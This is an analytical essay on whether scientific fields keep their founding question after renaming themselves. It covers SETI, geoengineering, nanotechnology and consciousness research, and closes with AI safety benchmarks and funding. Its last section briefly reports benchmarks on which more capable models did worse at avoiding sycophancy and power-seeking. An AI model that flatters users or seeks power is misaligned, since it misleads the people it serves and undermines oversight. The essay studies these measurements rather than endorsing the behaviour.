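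### What changed, and what the word contributed

Some of the new interest came from the discovery of planets around other stars. SETI's supporters had attached the search to planet-hunting once before, when NASA moved it into the Toward Other Planetary Systems program in 1992. Astronomers had only just reported the first planets outside the solar system then. By 2018 the Kepler space telescope had found thousands, some similar to Earth in size and temperature. Andrew Siemion, who leads the science for Breakthrough Listen, thinks these discoveries drove the new look at technosignatures. But most of those planets were known by 2016 and hadn't yet led to federal funding.

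Smith's long-standing interest in SETI explains the timing better. He told the workshop in a video that he thought he had read every book on the subject. He retired in January 2019, when Culberson also left after losing his seat, and Smith's bill never became law. There is little evidence that the field ever received the $20 million.

The word seems to have made little difference in Congress. It had been around for about ten years before the 2018 bill, and journalists still wrote headlines about looking for aliens, much as the Associated Press had in 1992. Duncan had used that description to get the money removed, but Smith, the chairman, liked the idea and didn't need a new word for it. A hostile chairman would probably have seen through the new word as easily as Bryan saw through the old one.

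The new term may have helped more inside NASA, where officials could invite work on technosignatures without openly reversing their position on "traditional SETI". New promised to change the wording of NASA's calls for proposals whatever Congress decided. In 2009, NASA wrote on a history page that it was still interested in astrobiology and in whether we are alone. It has since changed this to "astrobiology and technosignatures". Researchers adopted the term too. In one recent paper on a radio search, Nielsen found "technosignatures" throughout, "SETI" only a few times and "alien" nowhere.

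Permission to apply did not guarantee funding. The Council for the Advancement of Science Writing's *The search for extraterrestrial intelligence* quotes Wright as saying in October 2019, "We're not even writing proposals; we're asking for permission to write proposals." He hoped the survey in which American astronomers set their priorities every ten years would help. Science News' *It’s time to start taking the search for E.T. seriously, astronomers say* reported that his group planned at least nine papers for it, compared with a single SETI submission to the previous survey. The survey, published in 2021, made the search for habitable planets a priority but didn't propose a separate programme for technosignatures.

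NASA began to award some grants. In 2020 it funded a team that included Wright to work out how pollution and solar panels on distant planets would look through a telescope. The older, narrower idea of SETI would hardly have covered that project, so the new term may have helped it get funded. But it was an ordinary research grant, very small compared with the budget of the cancelled survey. The large sums still come from private donors. In 2023 the SETI Institute announced a gift of $200 million from the estate of Franklin Antonio, a co-founder of the chip company Qualcomm. That is ten times what the House bill had proposed, though the institute also spends money on astrobiology and education.

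## Geoengineering and the term climate intervention

Geoengineering is the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the climate to reduce global warming. In 2015 an American scientific committee proposed calling it "climate intervention" instead. SETI's critics mostly thought its researchers would never find anything, whereas many critics of geoengineering accept that it might work but object to anyone doing it, or even preparing to do it. A new name may reassure people who doubt that a field is real science, but it seems less likely to win over people who understand the aim and dislike it.

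### Two ways to counter warming

The word "geoengineering" covers two kinds of proposals. One, carbon dioxide removal, takes the gas out of the air, for instance by planting forests, speeding up the natural reactions between carbon dioxide and rock, or capturing the gas with machines and storing it underground. It acts on the cause of warming, but it would take decades to make much difference, and most large-scale methods cost at least as much as replacing fossil fuels.

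The other family leaves the carbon dioxide in the air and reflects more sunlight back into space. The two leading proposals are to put tiny particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, and to brighten clouds over the sea with salt spray. Volcanic eruptions have already cooled the planet by putting particles into the stratosphere. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide, and average temperatures fell by about 0.3°C for three years, according to the National Research Council's *Climate Intervention* (2015).

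Reflecting sunlight with particles in the stratosphere could cool the planet within a year or two, for less than a tenth of the cost of ending the world's use of fossil fuels. One country could probably afford to do it alone. But it wouldn't stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic, and it might damage the ozone layer and change rainfall. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a couple of years, so somebody would have to keep replacing them. If they stopped while carbon dioxide levels were still high, the warming that the particles had masked would arrive very quickly.

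### Fear of an excuse

The idea of reflecting sunlight is about as old as climate policy. In SRM360's *Different Takes*, the political scientist Ina Möller notes that the US president's science advisers suggested spreading reflective particles on the oceans in 1965, and that the National Academy of Sciences included a section on geoengineering in a 1992 report. But very few people researched the idea. Ben Kravitz, who entered the field in 2007, recalls reading every paper published on it in a couple of days.

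Many scientists avoided geoengineering because they feared that a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions, which economists call moral hazard. Physics World reported in 2009 that some were reluctant even to discuss the subject for this reason. Results are hard to use against this fear, because critics who hold it have more to worry about if the research succeeds. Exobiology's critics said that the field had no subject matter, so the discovery of a Martian microbe would have satisfied them.

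### Crutzen's essay and the Royal Society

Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, did the most to make the subject discussable. *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (Crutzen, 2006) starts from the dilemma that cleaning up air pollution saves lives but warms the planet. Sulphur from burning fossil fuels forms particles that contribute to more than 500,000 early deaths a year, but these particles also reflect sunlight and offset some of the warming. Crutzen suggested putting a much smaller amount of sulphur into the stratosphere, where particles last one to two years instead of about a week.

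Crutzen used the eruption of Pinatubo to estimate how much sulphur would be needed. Six months after the eruption, about 6 million tonnes of its sulphur remained in the stratosphere and reduced the planet's heating by 4.5 watts per square metre, or 0.75 watts for each million tonnes. Crutzen put the cooling from polluting particles at 1.4 watts. Replacing that cooling would take about 1.9 million tonnes of sulphur in the stratosphere, and cancelling the 4 watts from a doubling of carbon dioxide would take about 5.3 million. To maintain the smaller amount, people would have to add 1–2 million tonnes a year, at a cost of $25–50 billion. People were already emitting 55 million tonnes of sulphur a year near the ground.

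Crutzen thought it an advantage that people could stop at short notice if they saw bad side effects. They could safely stop a small dose, but stopping a large one would expose them to the sudden warming described above. He also insisted that cutting emissions would be far better, though he called the hope that governments would cut them enough "a pious wish". His main request was that research on climate engineering "should not be tabooed".

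The journal printed six critical commentaries alongside the essay. Mark Lawrence, who wrote one of them, now credits the exchange with helping to break the taboo. Möller is more sceptical, noting that American and British research bodies were already holding workshops in 2003 and 2004, which she thinks may have mattered at least as much. In her view, Crutzen's prize made him an ideal figurehead for growth that also had other causes. Crutzen wrote freely of "geo-engineering", so he did not need a softer name.

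The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, also kept the word "geoengineering". Its report *Geoengineering the climate* (2009) concluded that geoengineering was very likely to be technically possible, but that too little was known about its effects, costs and risks. The report called for research on both carbon removal and methods of reflecting sunlight, which it said should generally be considered separately, and it preferred carbon removal in most respects. John Shepherd, who chaired the working group, spoke of geoengineering without enthusiasm, calling it "the price we may have to pay for failure to act on climate change" in the Royal Society's *Stop emitting CO2 or geoengineering could be our only hope* (2009). But the STEPS Centre, a British research group, thought the study legitimised further research. By 2009, the field had gained considerable scientific standing under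 its original name.

### A committee rejects the word in its own name

The CIA requested the American study in 2013, according to a *Science* article quoted in the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment's *Media coverage of NAS "Climate Intervention" reports* (2015). Scientists urged the National Research Council to involve civilian agencies, and three of them eventually paid about a tenth of the cost. The council called its panel the Committee on Geoengineering Climate, but when the panel published its findings in February 2015, it said it preferred the term "climate intervention".

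It gave two reasons. "Geoengineering" already had another meaning in geological engineering, and "engineering" suggested a more precise and controllable process than these methods might be.

The first reason is routine, but the second is unusual, because the climate committee chose a name that implied less control than the old one. Hinton's group, by contrast, chose a name that made its rivals sound shallow, and NASA chose one that made a search for aliens sound like ordinary radio astronomy. The committee also wrote of "albedo modification" (albedo is the share of sunlight that a surface reflects), a more modest term than the Royal Society's "solar radiation management". These choices matched the committee's findings that nobody could yet quantify the risks of reflecting sunlight, and its opposition to any use on a scale that would alter the climate.

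So this renaming wasn't simply promotion, although the new word had some appeal. Marcia McNutt, who chaired the committee, told reporters that an intervention is "an action that is meant to improve" (quoted in Svoboda 2015, *Geoengineering*). People who fear scientific arrogance may also find a modest name more reassuring than a confident one.

The new name didn't reassure opponents. The Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment's *Civil Society statements on release of NAS “Climate Intervention” reports* (2015) includes statements from three groups, none of which based its position on the name. Pat Mooney of the ETC Group, which campaigns against the technology, said the committee had "rebranded" solar radiation management. He argued that if governments accepted a Plan B, they would give up on Plan A, cutting emissions. Friends of the Earth called geoengineering a distraction that would let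 the biggest polluters carry on. The Natural Resources Defense Council supported research, partly because the risks were so poorly understood.

### Who used the new term

Journalists mostly ignored the change. Svoboda found that only *Science*, which McNutt edited, seemed to have used "climate intervention" in a headline, and it also ran one article under "climate engineering". Most other publications used "geoengineering", and a few wrote of "hacking" the climate or the planet.

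In January 2018 the American Geophysical Union (AGU), the largest association of earth and space scientists, replaced "geoengineering solutions" with "climate intervention" in its official position, according to its magazine Eos. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the term had caught on, because McNutt and Ken Caldeira, both members of the 2015 committee, were on the panel that drafted the new statement. Two months before the change, a House of Representatives committee held a hearing on the subject with "Geoengineering" in its title. The AGU itself still used the old word for publicity in 2024, when its press office announced a set of research principles under the headline *Ethical framework aims to counter risks of geoengineering research*.

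Even the National Academies, the parent body of the National Research Council, went back to "geoengineering" in *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021). The report's committee considered "solar climate intervention", but some people felt it might suggest intervening in the climate of the sun. The committee chose "solar geoengineering" because scientists, journalists and the public already used that term.

The climate scientist Michael Mann thought this term was still too flattering. Mann (2021), *My Comments on New National Academy Report on Geoengineering*, objects that it implies people would be turning down the sun. Many computer models do represent geoengineering that way. The first climate simulation of the idea, which Crutzen cited, made the sun 1.8 percent dimmer. Real particles would react with other chemicals, drift and affect clouds, so their effects are much harder to predict than those of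 a dimmer sun. The 2015 committee had made a similar objection to the word "engineering", but Mann was criticizing that committee's successors.

Supporters of further research now use several names for the field. The campaign group SilverLining uses "solar climate intervention", SRM360 uses "sunlight reflection methods", and the British government's funding agency uses "climate cooling". Opponents nearly always say "geoengineering", but so do many of the researchers, so using the old word does not reliably show which side someone is on.

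### Carbon removal goes its own way

The 2015 committee published its findings in two volumes, one on carbon removal and one on reflecting sunlight, and hoped that scientists and policymakers would keep the two subjects separate. It recommended investment to develop carbon removal for use on a global scale, but only research on reflecting sunlight. One of the study's reviewers, writing in Legal Planet's *Climate Engineering*, thought the argument over terms was mostly useless and called the two subjects "Carbon stuff" and "Sunlight stuff". But he agreed that they had to be considered separately, and described carbon removal as much like cutting emissions in reverse.

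By 2021 carbon removal had largely become part of ordinary climate policy. The National Academies committee placed carbon removal, emissions cuts and adaptation to warming at the centre of the response to climate change. It treated reflecting sunlight as a possible addition that still needed study.

The separate volumes probably helped carbon removal, since a government could now support it without seeming to endorse spraying the stratosphere. But the Royal Society had recommended separate treatment six years earlier, and the need to limit total emissions seems to have mattered more. To have a two-thirds chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, people could emit no more than about 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide after 2017. By 2019 they were emitting about 43 billion a year, which would use up the allowance in under ten years. Temperatures stop rising only when net emissions reach zero,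 and governments that can't eliminate every source have to remove some carbon to reach that point.

Moral hazard applies to carbon removal too. Mooney argued that oil companies would use the promise of future carbon capture to justify extracting more now. This objection has been less of an obstacle, perhaps because carbon removal is too slow and expensive to be a good substitute for cutting emissions. Carbon removal also serves the aim of people who want less carbon dioxide in the air. Some carbon removal methods remain contested, and Zhang (2024), *American Geophysical Union Proposes Ethics for Geoengineering*, reports that the AGU's 2024 principles still cover both families.

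The committee gave both families of techniques the new name at the same time, but only one became much more acceptable. This is good evidence that the name made little difference. If anything, separating the two left sunlight reflection more exposed to criticism, because "geoengineering" increasingly meant only the more alarming half of the subject.

### Research on reflecting sunlight since 2021

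The 2021 committee proposed that the US government spend $100–200 million over five years on research into reflecting sunlight. It would allow outdoor releases only as a last resort, and only in amounts less than a hundredth of what could detectably change global temperature or harm the environment. It also acknowledged that a research programme might "legitimize" the technology, weaken efforts to cut emissions and create a group of people with an interest in using it. So even a committee that supported the research saw legitimacy, which researchers in other fields wanted, as a risk.

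Researchers have found it difficult to run outdoor experiments, whatever the field is called. A Harvard team that included the physicist David Keith spent years planning to release a small amount of material from a balloon, but abandoned the project in March 2024 before releasing any. Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024) describes fierce opposition to experiments in the United States, Sweden and Mexico. In January 2023 the Mexican government said it would ban solar geoengineering, after a start-up launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide there without permission.

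According to SRM360, the largest funder is now the British government, whose Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a £56.8 million programme, Exploring Climate Cooling. That was about $76 million at the exchange rate when ARIA announced the projects, so the United States had evidently not come near even the lower figure its own committee proposed. Symes (2026), *Exploring Climate Cooling*, reports that the money supports 22 projects, many with no outdoor experiment. One team in the Philippines, for instance, is asking people who live near volcanoes how eruptions affect their local weather.

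Five of the projects include outdoor experiments, which ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* describes in detail. By late 2026 only one team had carried out an ARIA-funded experiment, pumping seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it. Another hopes to electrically charge a patch of fog about the size of a tennis court in winter 2027. A third plans to carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere in a container and bring all of it back. British tests of sea spray won't begin before 2028. Local communities can ask for changes to each experiment, and an independent committee reviews the plans.

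ARIA says it wants to learn whether cooling methods could ever be safe and governable, and that it isn't funding their use. This question is narrower than Crutzen's proposal but has not replaced it, because anyone deciding whether to put sulphur in the stratosphere would need the answer. The programme drew the usual criticism despite its name. *The Guardian* described the projects as "geoengineering experiments", and Mann and fellow climate scientist Raymond Pierrehumbert called the work a "dangerous distraction", as the encyclopaedia article *Exploring Climate Cooling Programme* records.

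ARIA also argues that public research is needed because venture capitalists have begun to back private cooling companies. A company that earns money only if somebody uses its technology has a reason to play down the risks. The public programme can at least require the teams it funds to publish their data and let other researchers use their patents free of charge, though it can't require this of companies it doesn't fund.

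### Bans in American states

Since 2023, lawmakers in 38 US states have introduced 133 bills to ban solar geoengineering, weather modification or both, according to the University of Houston Law Center (2026). Tennessee enacted a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Republicans have led this effort, and many of their bills also cover cloud seeding, which several states have used for decades to increase rain and snow.

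Some supporters of the bans believe that the government is already spraying chemicals from aircraft. Xataka On's *States Are Moving to Ban Weather Modification, Enshrining Conspiracy Into Law* quotes a statement in Tennessee's law that federal agencies or people working for them "may conduct geoengineering experiments by intentionally dispersing chemicals into the atmosphere". The belief is older than the bans. Svoboda linked the highest peak in Google searches for "geoengineering" before 2015 to a documentary about such spraying. Researchers therefore had a good reason to want another word, although people who suspect a cover-up might well see a new name as further evidence of one.

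Legislators don't always distinguish between the two families either. The Daily Climate's *Florida moves to criminalize climate engineering and chemical weather experiments* reports that the Florida bill's sponsor, Ileana Garcia, listed rock weathering, a way of removing carbon, among the activities that concerned her. Under her bill, offenders would face felony charges and fines of up to $100,000.

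A new name would not help researchers avoid these laws. Tennessee bans releasing chemicals to affect temperature, weather or the intensity of sunlight, whatever the experiment is called. The Houston law centre proposes that states issue permits instead, which would allow supervised research but prohibit unauthorised releases. More than 20 other legislatures considered bans in 2026.

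## What separates the cases where the founding question survived

Researchers still openly study whether people could cool the planet, so geoengineering's founding question has survived inside its own field. The same is true of three of the other seven fields, but it is hard to say what the four have in common.

In the table, "inside" means that people who hold ordinary posts in the field and draw on its main sources of funding work on the founding question. "Outside" means the people working on it depend mostly on separate funding, such as donations. "Hardly at all" means only a few people still work on it.

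| Field | Name | Founding question | People | Money | Did acceptance follow? | Founding question now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Kept, with a new definition | Replaced | Mostly new | Large public programme | Yes, but not for Drexler | Outside |
| Consciousness research | Kept | Postponed | Many newcomers | Grew | Yes | Inside |
| Artificial intelligence | Often avoided from the 1990s, later restored | Postponed | A new generation | Governments, then investors | Yes, after 2012 | Inside |
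| Neural networks | Changed | Replaced | Same core, then many newcomers | A charity, then companies | Yes, after 2012 | Hardly at all |
| Parapsychology | Changed | Replaced | Mostly new | Always scarce | Only in part | Hardly at all |
| Astrobiology | Changed | Added to | Same core, plus other disciplines | NASA throughout | Yes | Inside |
| SETI | Changed twice | Kept, later added to | Mostly the same | Public, then private | No, then in part | Outside |
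| Geoengineering | Change proposed, rarely used | Kept | Mostly the same | Small, partly public | Yes for carbon removal, in part for reflecting sunlight | Inside |

Changing the name seems to have made no difference to whether the founding question survived. It survived in one of the two fields that kept their names and in three of the six that changed theirs or tried to.

How researchers treated the founding question looks more important. The question survived inside four of the five fields where they kept, postponed or added to it, and inside none of the three where they replaced it. But this comparison is partly circular, because people call a question "postponed" once somebody has gone back to it. In 1991, for example, most observers would have said AI researchers had replaced their question.

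The neural networks row covers only the hope of learning how the brain works. Hinton's group also wanted to build machines that learn, and if that was the real founding aim, the field belongs under "inside".

### The two hardest codings

Consciousness research counts as "inside" only if the founding question includes why an experience feels the way it does. If the question is why brain activity feels like anything at all, hardly anybody is running experiments on it. A recent review, *Illuminating consciousness*, shows how both readings can seem right. It begins with the hard problem, but its discussion of the science uses "consciousness" mainly to mean being awake or recognising a stimulus, and the neural correlates of these.

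Some of the field's leaders would also like to see less work on grand theories. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) reports on a paper in which Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, a past president and the president-elect of the field's main society, conclude that such theories have not proved worthwhile. The theories Highfield discusses include Tononi's, which starts from experience, so the founding question might get less attention if Goodale and Owen's colleagues agree with them.

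Nanotechnology is difficult for the opposite reason, because the evidence for "inside" is getting stronger. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes a very small version of what Drexler proposed. The researchers, who work for CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, fixed tall molecules to a silicon surface, each holding up a pair of carbon atoms, and cooled everything to 4 degrees above absolute zero. Then they lowered a silicon chip onto one of the molecules. The carbon pair bonded to a spot on the chip where they had removed two hydrogen atoms, and when they pulled the chip away, the molecule snapped and left the carbon on the chip. They had set the voltage to zero, so they attribute the transfer to mechanical force.

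By repeating this, the researchers drew an X in 18 carbon atoms and joined new pairs of atoms to carbon they had already placed. Of the 351 attempts they tabulated, 327 produced the intended structure. The reaction needed neither water nor an enzyme, though Smalley had conceded that a few reactions like it might work. Drexler wanted a factory about as reliable as a computer, but at this success rate, fewer than one in a thousand objects needing a hundred steps would be made without a mistake.

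Nanotechnology counts as "outside" because a private company did this work, but government laboratories are doing related work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have built an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. They want new materials, not a machine that makes things, but someone who thinks Drexler's founding question was whether people could build with single atoms and molecules would call that "inside". GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) drew the same distinction, finding little explicit academic interest in Drexler's goal but active research on techniques that might lead to it.

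As classified here, the founding question survived inside four of the eight fields, including consciousness research but not nanotechnology. The total would be three if only consciousness research were reclassified and five if only nanotechnology were. If both were reclassified, it would still be four, with nanotechnology replacing consciousness research.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that researchers keep questions they can make progress on and drop the rest. AI fits this best, since interest in human-level intelligence faded when programs failed and revived when neural networks began to work. SETI fits worst, because neither it nor astrobiology has found alien life, yet NASA has consistently funded only astrobiology.

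That difference suggests that whether the founding question survives depends on who controls the money and the definition of the field. SETI had much the same people, equipment and question before and after the Senate's 1993 vote, and the vote alone moved the search to private donors. Nanotechnology seems to fit too, except that nobody built an assembler even in countries where American officials had no say. Neural networks fit this explanation worst. Hinton's group chose the name and had its own money, but most of the people who took up the method after 2012 weren't interested in how the brain learns.

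A third possibility is that the founding question survives if the working question produces evidence about it. Work on the limits of life helps astrobiologists search for aliens, whereas studies of coatings don't show whether an assembler would work, and card guessing provides no evidence about life after death. Consciousness research doesn't fit this pattern. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, argues that scientists want to know which brain activity constitutes an experience, but have no evident way to distinguish it from activity that merely accompanies it. If he is right, decades of work on correlates have revealed little about the founding question, yet some researchers have returned to it anyway.

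Outside events are the last possible explanation. The 2012 image recognition contest fits best, because companies were openly pursuing human-level AI within a few years of it. Its effect can't be separated from that of feasibility, though, since the result was also evidence that the methods worked. The Martian meteorite is a cleaner example, because it brought in money even though most specialists came to reject the finding. SETI again fits badly, because SETI researchers still depend mainly on donors even after astronomers found thousands of planets around other stars, which is about as helpful an event as the field could hope for short of a signal.

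Events also seem to help a field more reliably than they help its founding question. *The Search for Consciousness* (Mahajan, 2026) describes the excitement of the early 1990s, when a new kind of scanner let scientists watch changes in a living brain while a person was thinking. The scanner helped them look for correlates of experience but did not show why those changes came with experience.

The working question's relevance is probably the best of the four explanations. It fits six of the eight fields, failing only for consciousness research and for SETI, whose searches bear directly on the founding question but public funders stayed away. This is limited support, because coin tosses would get at least six of eight outcomes right about one time in seven, and it is easy to judge a working question relevant when one already knows that the founding question survived.

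### How little eight cases can carry

Suppose the eight fields were a random sample of all the fields that ever reframed themselves, and the founding question survived inside four of them. The estimated survival rate would be 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 16 to 84 percent. If the true rate were 16 percent, a sample of eight would contain four or more survivals only about once in 40 tries, and four or fewer would be just as rare if the true rate were 84 percent.

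Reclassifying one of the hard cases shifts the interval but doesn't narrow it much. Three survivals out of eight give about 9 to 76 percent, and five give about 24 to 91 percent. So the cases can't show whether a field that reframes itself usually keeps or loses its founding question.

The eight cases are also not a random sample, because all of them were famous or controversial enough for somebody to write their histories. Most fields that changed their name and then vanished left no such record, and if there were many of them, the real survival rate is below half. The sample also excludes fields that won acceptance without changing their name or question, because they fall outside a study of reframing. Without them for comparison, we can't tell whether reframing helped.

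Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how studying mainly successful cases can mislead. She tested the claim that developing countries grow faster when their governments suppress trade unions. Scholars had mostly studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown quickly while controlling labour. Geddes scored each country from 1 to 4 for repression. Among East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world, where many slow-growing countries had suppressed their unions just as hard, it accounted for 7 percent, and the slope was slightly negative.

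The eight fields had different outcomes, which makes comparing them a little more informative. But reframing may itself affect which fields last long enough to study. Waldner and Smith's *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* describes this problem for countries. Suppose a new name keeps weak fields alive. Weak fields that changed their names would still be around, while those that didn't would have disappeared. The renamed fields would then look weaker on average than the other survivors, even though the new name had helped them.

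### A broader sample

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment recorded the histories of ten academic fields that each aimed to build a technology, including fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, lab-grown meat and early AI. For most years from 1920 to 2020, they noted whether each of 29 factors was present, such as a working prototype, a prestigious advocate or at least $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders who could accept failure. They also judged when each field became self-sustaining, meaning that it could attract money and people without relying on one small group.

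Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years. The two that didn't were atomically precise manufacturing, which is roughly Drexler's programme, and a plan to reverse ageing. Both had risk-tolerant funding for a decade or more, so money was not enough. Unlike the other eight, they had no early prototype and faced opposition from mainstream scientists. Most of the successful fields had no prestigious advocate when they became self-sustaining.

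The importance of prototypes supports the results view, but only weakly, as Snodin says, because he and Kinniment probably knew of the two failures through communities that like very ambitious ideas. If a factor is absent from exactly two of the ten fields, there is a one in 45 chance that those two are the failures by luck, so with 29 factors to try, one such match would not be very surprising. Two matches are harder to attribute to chance, but they may have the same cause, since scientists are more likely to oppose a field that has nothing to show them.

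The method has other problems. The researchers usually spent only 10 to 20 hours on a field, and the same person judged both the factors and the year of success, which could make the two seem more closely connected than they were. They also favored fields developed at universities. The project's *Overview* explains that they collected data on reusable spaceflight but left it out because it was mostly developed outside universities.

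Snodin and Kinniment's *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* measures whether a field lasted, not what happened to its founding question, which is the larger difficulty in using it to study reframing. It dates AI's success to the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and its data on AI stop in 1974, before AI researchers began avoiding the name. It does supply some of the missing successes, however. RNA vaccine researchers were neglected for about a decade after the treatment proved dangerous in animals. Snodin and Kinniment attribute their recovery to two scientists who found a way to prevent the inflammation, and a new name plays no part in their account.

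Much larger samples exist, but they measure even less of what matters here. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2022) used about 1.5 million papers to follow 175 fields but could analyse only 72, partly because its method needed fields with a single peak. That method would exclude a field that collapsed and came back, as neural networks did. Counting papers also can't show whether anyone is still working on the founding question. To find that out, researchers would have to read the histories of perhaps a hundred fields, including dead ones, and agree on the codings before knowing the outcomes.

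### How the three views fare

Any verdict on the three views is provisional until somebody does that. The results view best explains why researchers drop a founding question, which is usually that they can't make progress on it. AI researchers dropped theirs for this reason while they were still proud of their field's name. The evidence for the loss view is more limited. Officials and chemists with a large programme to protect left Drexler's reactions almost unexplored, and Cowie and colleagues have now shown that at least one of them works.

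The entry view is strongest on whether anyone returns to the founding question, though only narrowly. Koch and DeepMind's founders returned to their fields' founding questions before any breakthrough prompted them, but most of the others who took up human-level AI waited until after 2012. The loss view is right that most people in consciousness research and astrobiology still study something easier than the founding question.

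The cases clearly favour the view that results, rather than new names, bring in money. The best counterexample is Britain's Alvey programme, but fear of Japan had already secured that money. SETI lost its funding despite taking a duller name, and of the two kinds of geoengineering renamed in 2015, only carbon removal became widely accepted.

Careful methods can only partly replace findings, so the results view is closest to right here too. Parapsychologists gained a lasting affiliation with the AAAS through their methods alone, but few jobs and little money. Astrobiologists haven't found life beyond Earth, but they have had other discoveries to offer NASA in the meantime.

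## What the precedents predict for AI safety, and how the predictions are faring

Eight fields are too few to predict what will happen to AI safety, but each of the three views implies something that people can already check. If the loss view is right, the work accepted as safety research should drift towards whatever is easy or useful for products. If the entry view is right, the field's new standing should bring people and institutions back to the question of losing control of AI. If the results view is right, researchers should have changed their minds because of what AI models did, and hardly at all because someone reworded the concern.

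### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Companies usually report scores on safety benchmarks to show that a new model is safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether those scores would have risen anyway as models became more capable. If so, a company could announce progress on safety just by training a bigger model.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread, then found the weighted sum of scores that varied most from model to model. This "capabilities score" accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the benchmark scores. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation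 of 100 percent means the rankings are in the same order, and −100 percent means they are in reverse order. For comparison, the mathematics scores of the two main American college admission tests correlate at about 82 percent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgment | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
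| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that unlock harmful answers | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking in text games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. Their result for scalable oversight fits the loss view best. Researchers used sets of hard questions to study how people could check a more capable system, and a model can do better on these questions just by being more capable. Those researchers could reply that a proper experiment keeps the model fixed and tests whether a method helps people supervise it. Ren and colleagues accept that such rules exist, but say researchers tend to drop them once a benchmark becomes popular.

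The results at the bottom of the table fit the loss view badly. More capable models did worse at avoiding flattery and power-seeking, so nobody could score well on those tests just by building a larger model, and researchers had written them anyway. A high correlation also doesn't make a property unimportant. If truthfulness improves with scale, safety researchers may be wise to work on something that doesn't. And the table can't show whether the field has drifted, because nobody ran the same analysis on the benchmarks of 2016.

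Ren and colleagues attribute the confusion to three things. People assume that anything from a famous safety researcher is safety research, companies want good publicity, and applicants describe ordinary capability work as safety because grant-makers will pay for it. Chemists did much the same with "nanotechnology". But Ren and colleagues want more measurement rather than Wentworth's remedy, and they call alignment theory counterproductive. Their senior author, Dan Hendrycks, had also led *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, so he had helped restate the worry for machine learning researchers and was now criticizing what those researchers had done with it.

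Later tests support the complaint about measurement more than the claim about capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general ability and its reluctance to take dangerous actions. It measured ability with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Ren and colleagues had tested the same leaderboard as an alignment benchmark, so researchers are not using "alignment" and "capability" consistently.

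*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently. One widely used bias test has questions like "Maria and John both go to the gym. Who is strong?" The right answer is that you can't tell. A biased model says John, but a model that reasons badly might too, and accuracy on this test correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias tests. Companies often report only this bias result for a new model.

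Some scores are misleading, not just ambiguous. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The correct answer is "unsafe" for 52.7 percent of the records, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7 percent of the time. The test's headline score combines these two rates as 2 × (1 × 0.527) / (1 + 0.527), which gives 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

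### Where attention and money went

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has moved furthest from the founding question. The number of preprints on it and closely related methods rose from about 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, mostly because companies now use such methods to finish training commercial chatbots. Few of the people writing those papers would call them safety research.

Several groups that had studied the founding question directly also closed or changed course. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran at Oxford, closed in April 2024. MIRI gave up technical research that year for communications and policy. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on how to control superintelligent systems. It disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. This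 is roughly what the loss view predicts, though MIRI fits less well because it still cares only about the founding question but no longer expects research to answer it in time.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorts 1,780 safety papers by the risks they discuss. The most common were poor modelling choices, systems that fit their training data too closely, and faulty benchmarks. An engineer with no interest in superintelligence could work on any of these. However, systems that pursue the wrong goals also came up often. The sorting also relied on one person reading titles and abstracts.

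Funding doesn't fit the loss view's pattern very well. Preprints on the inner workings of neural networks rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, yet donors and governments gave only about $1 million in grants specifically for this work, presumably because companies pay for much of it. Tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour had almost no dedicated grants before 2024 but then attracted about $97 million, mostly from governments, although part of that is announced budgets rather than money spent. Governments that pay for these tests want to know what a model might do, which is closer to the founding question than to the goal of building a better chatbot.

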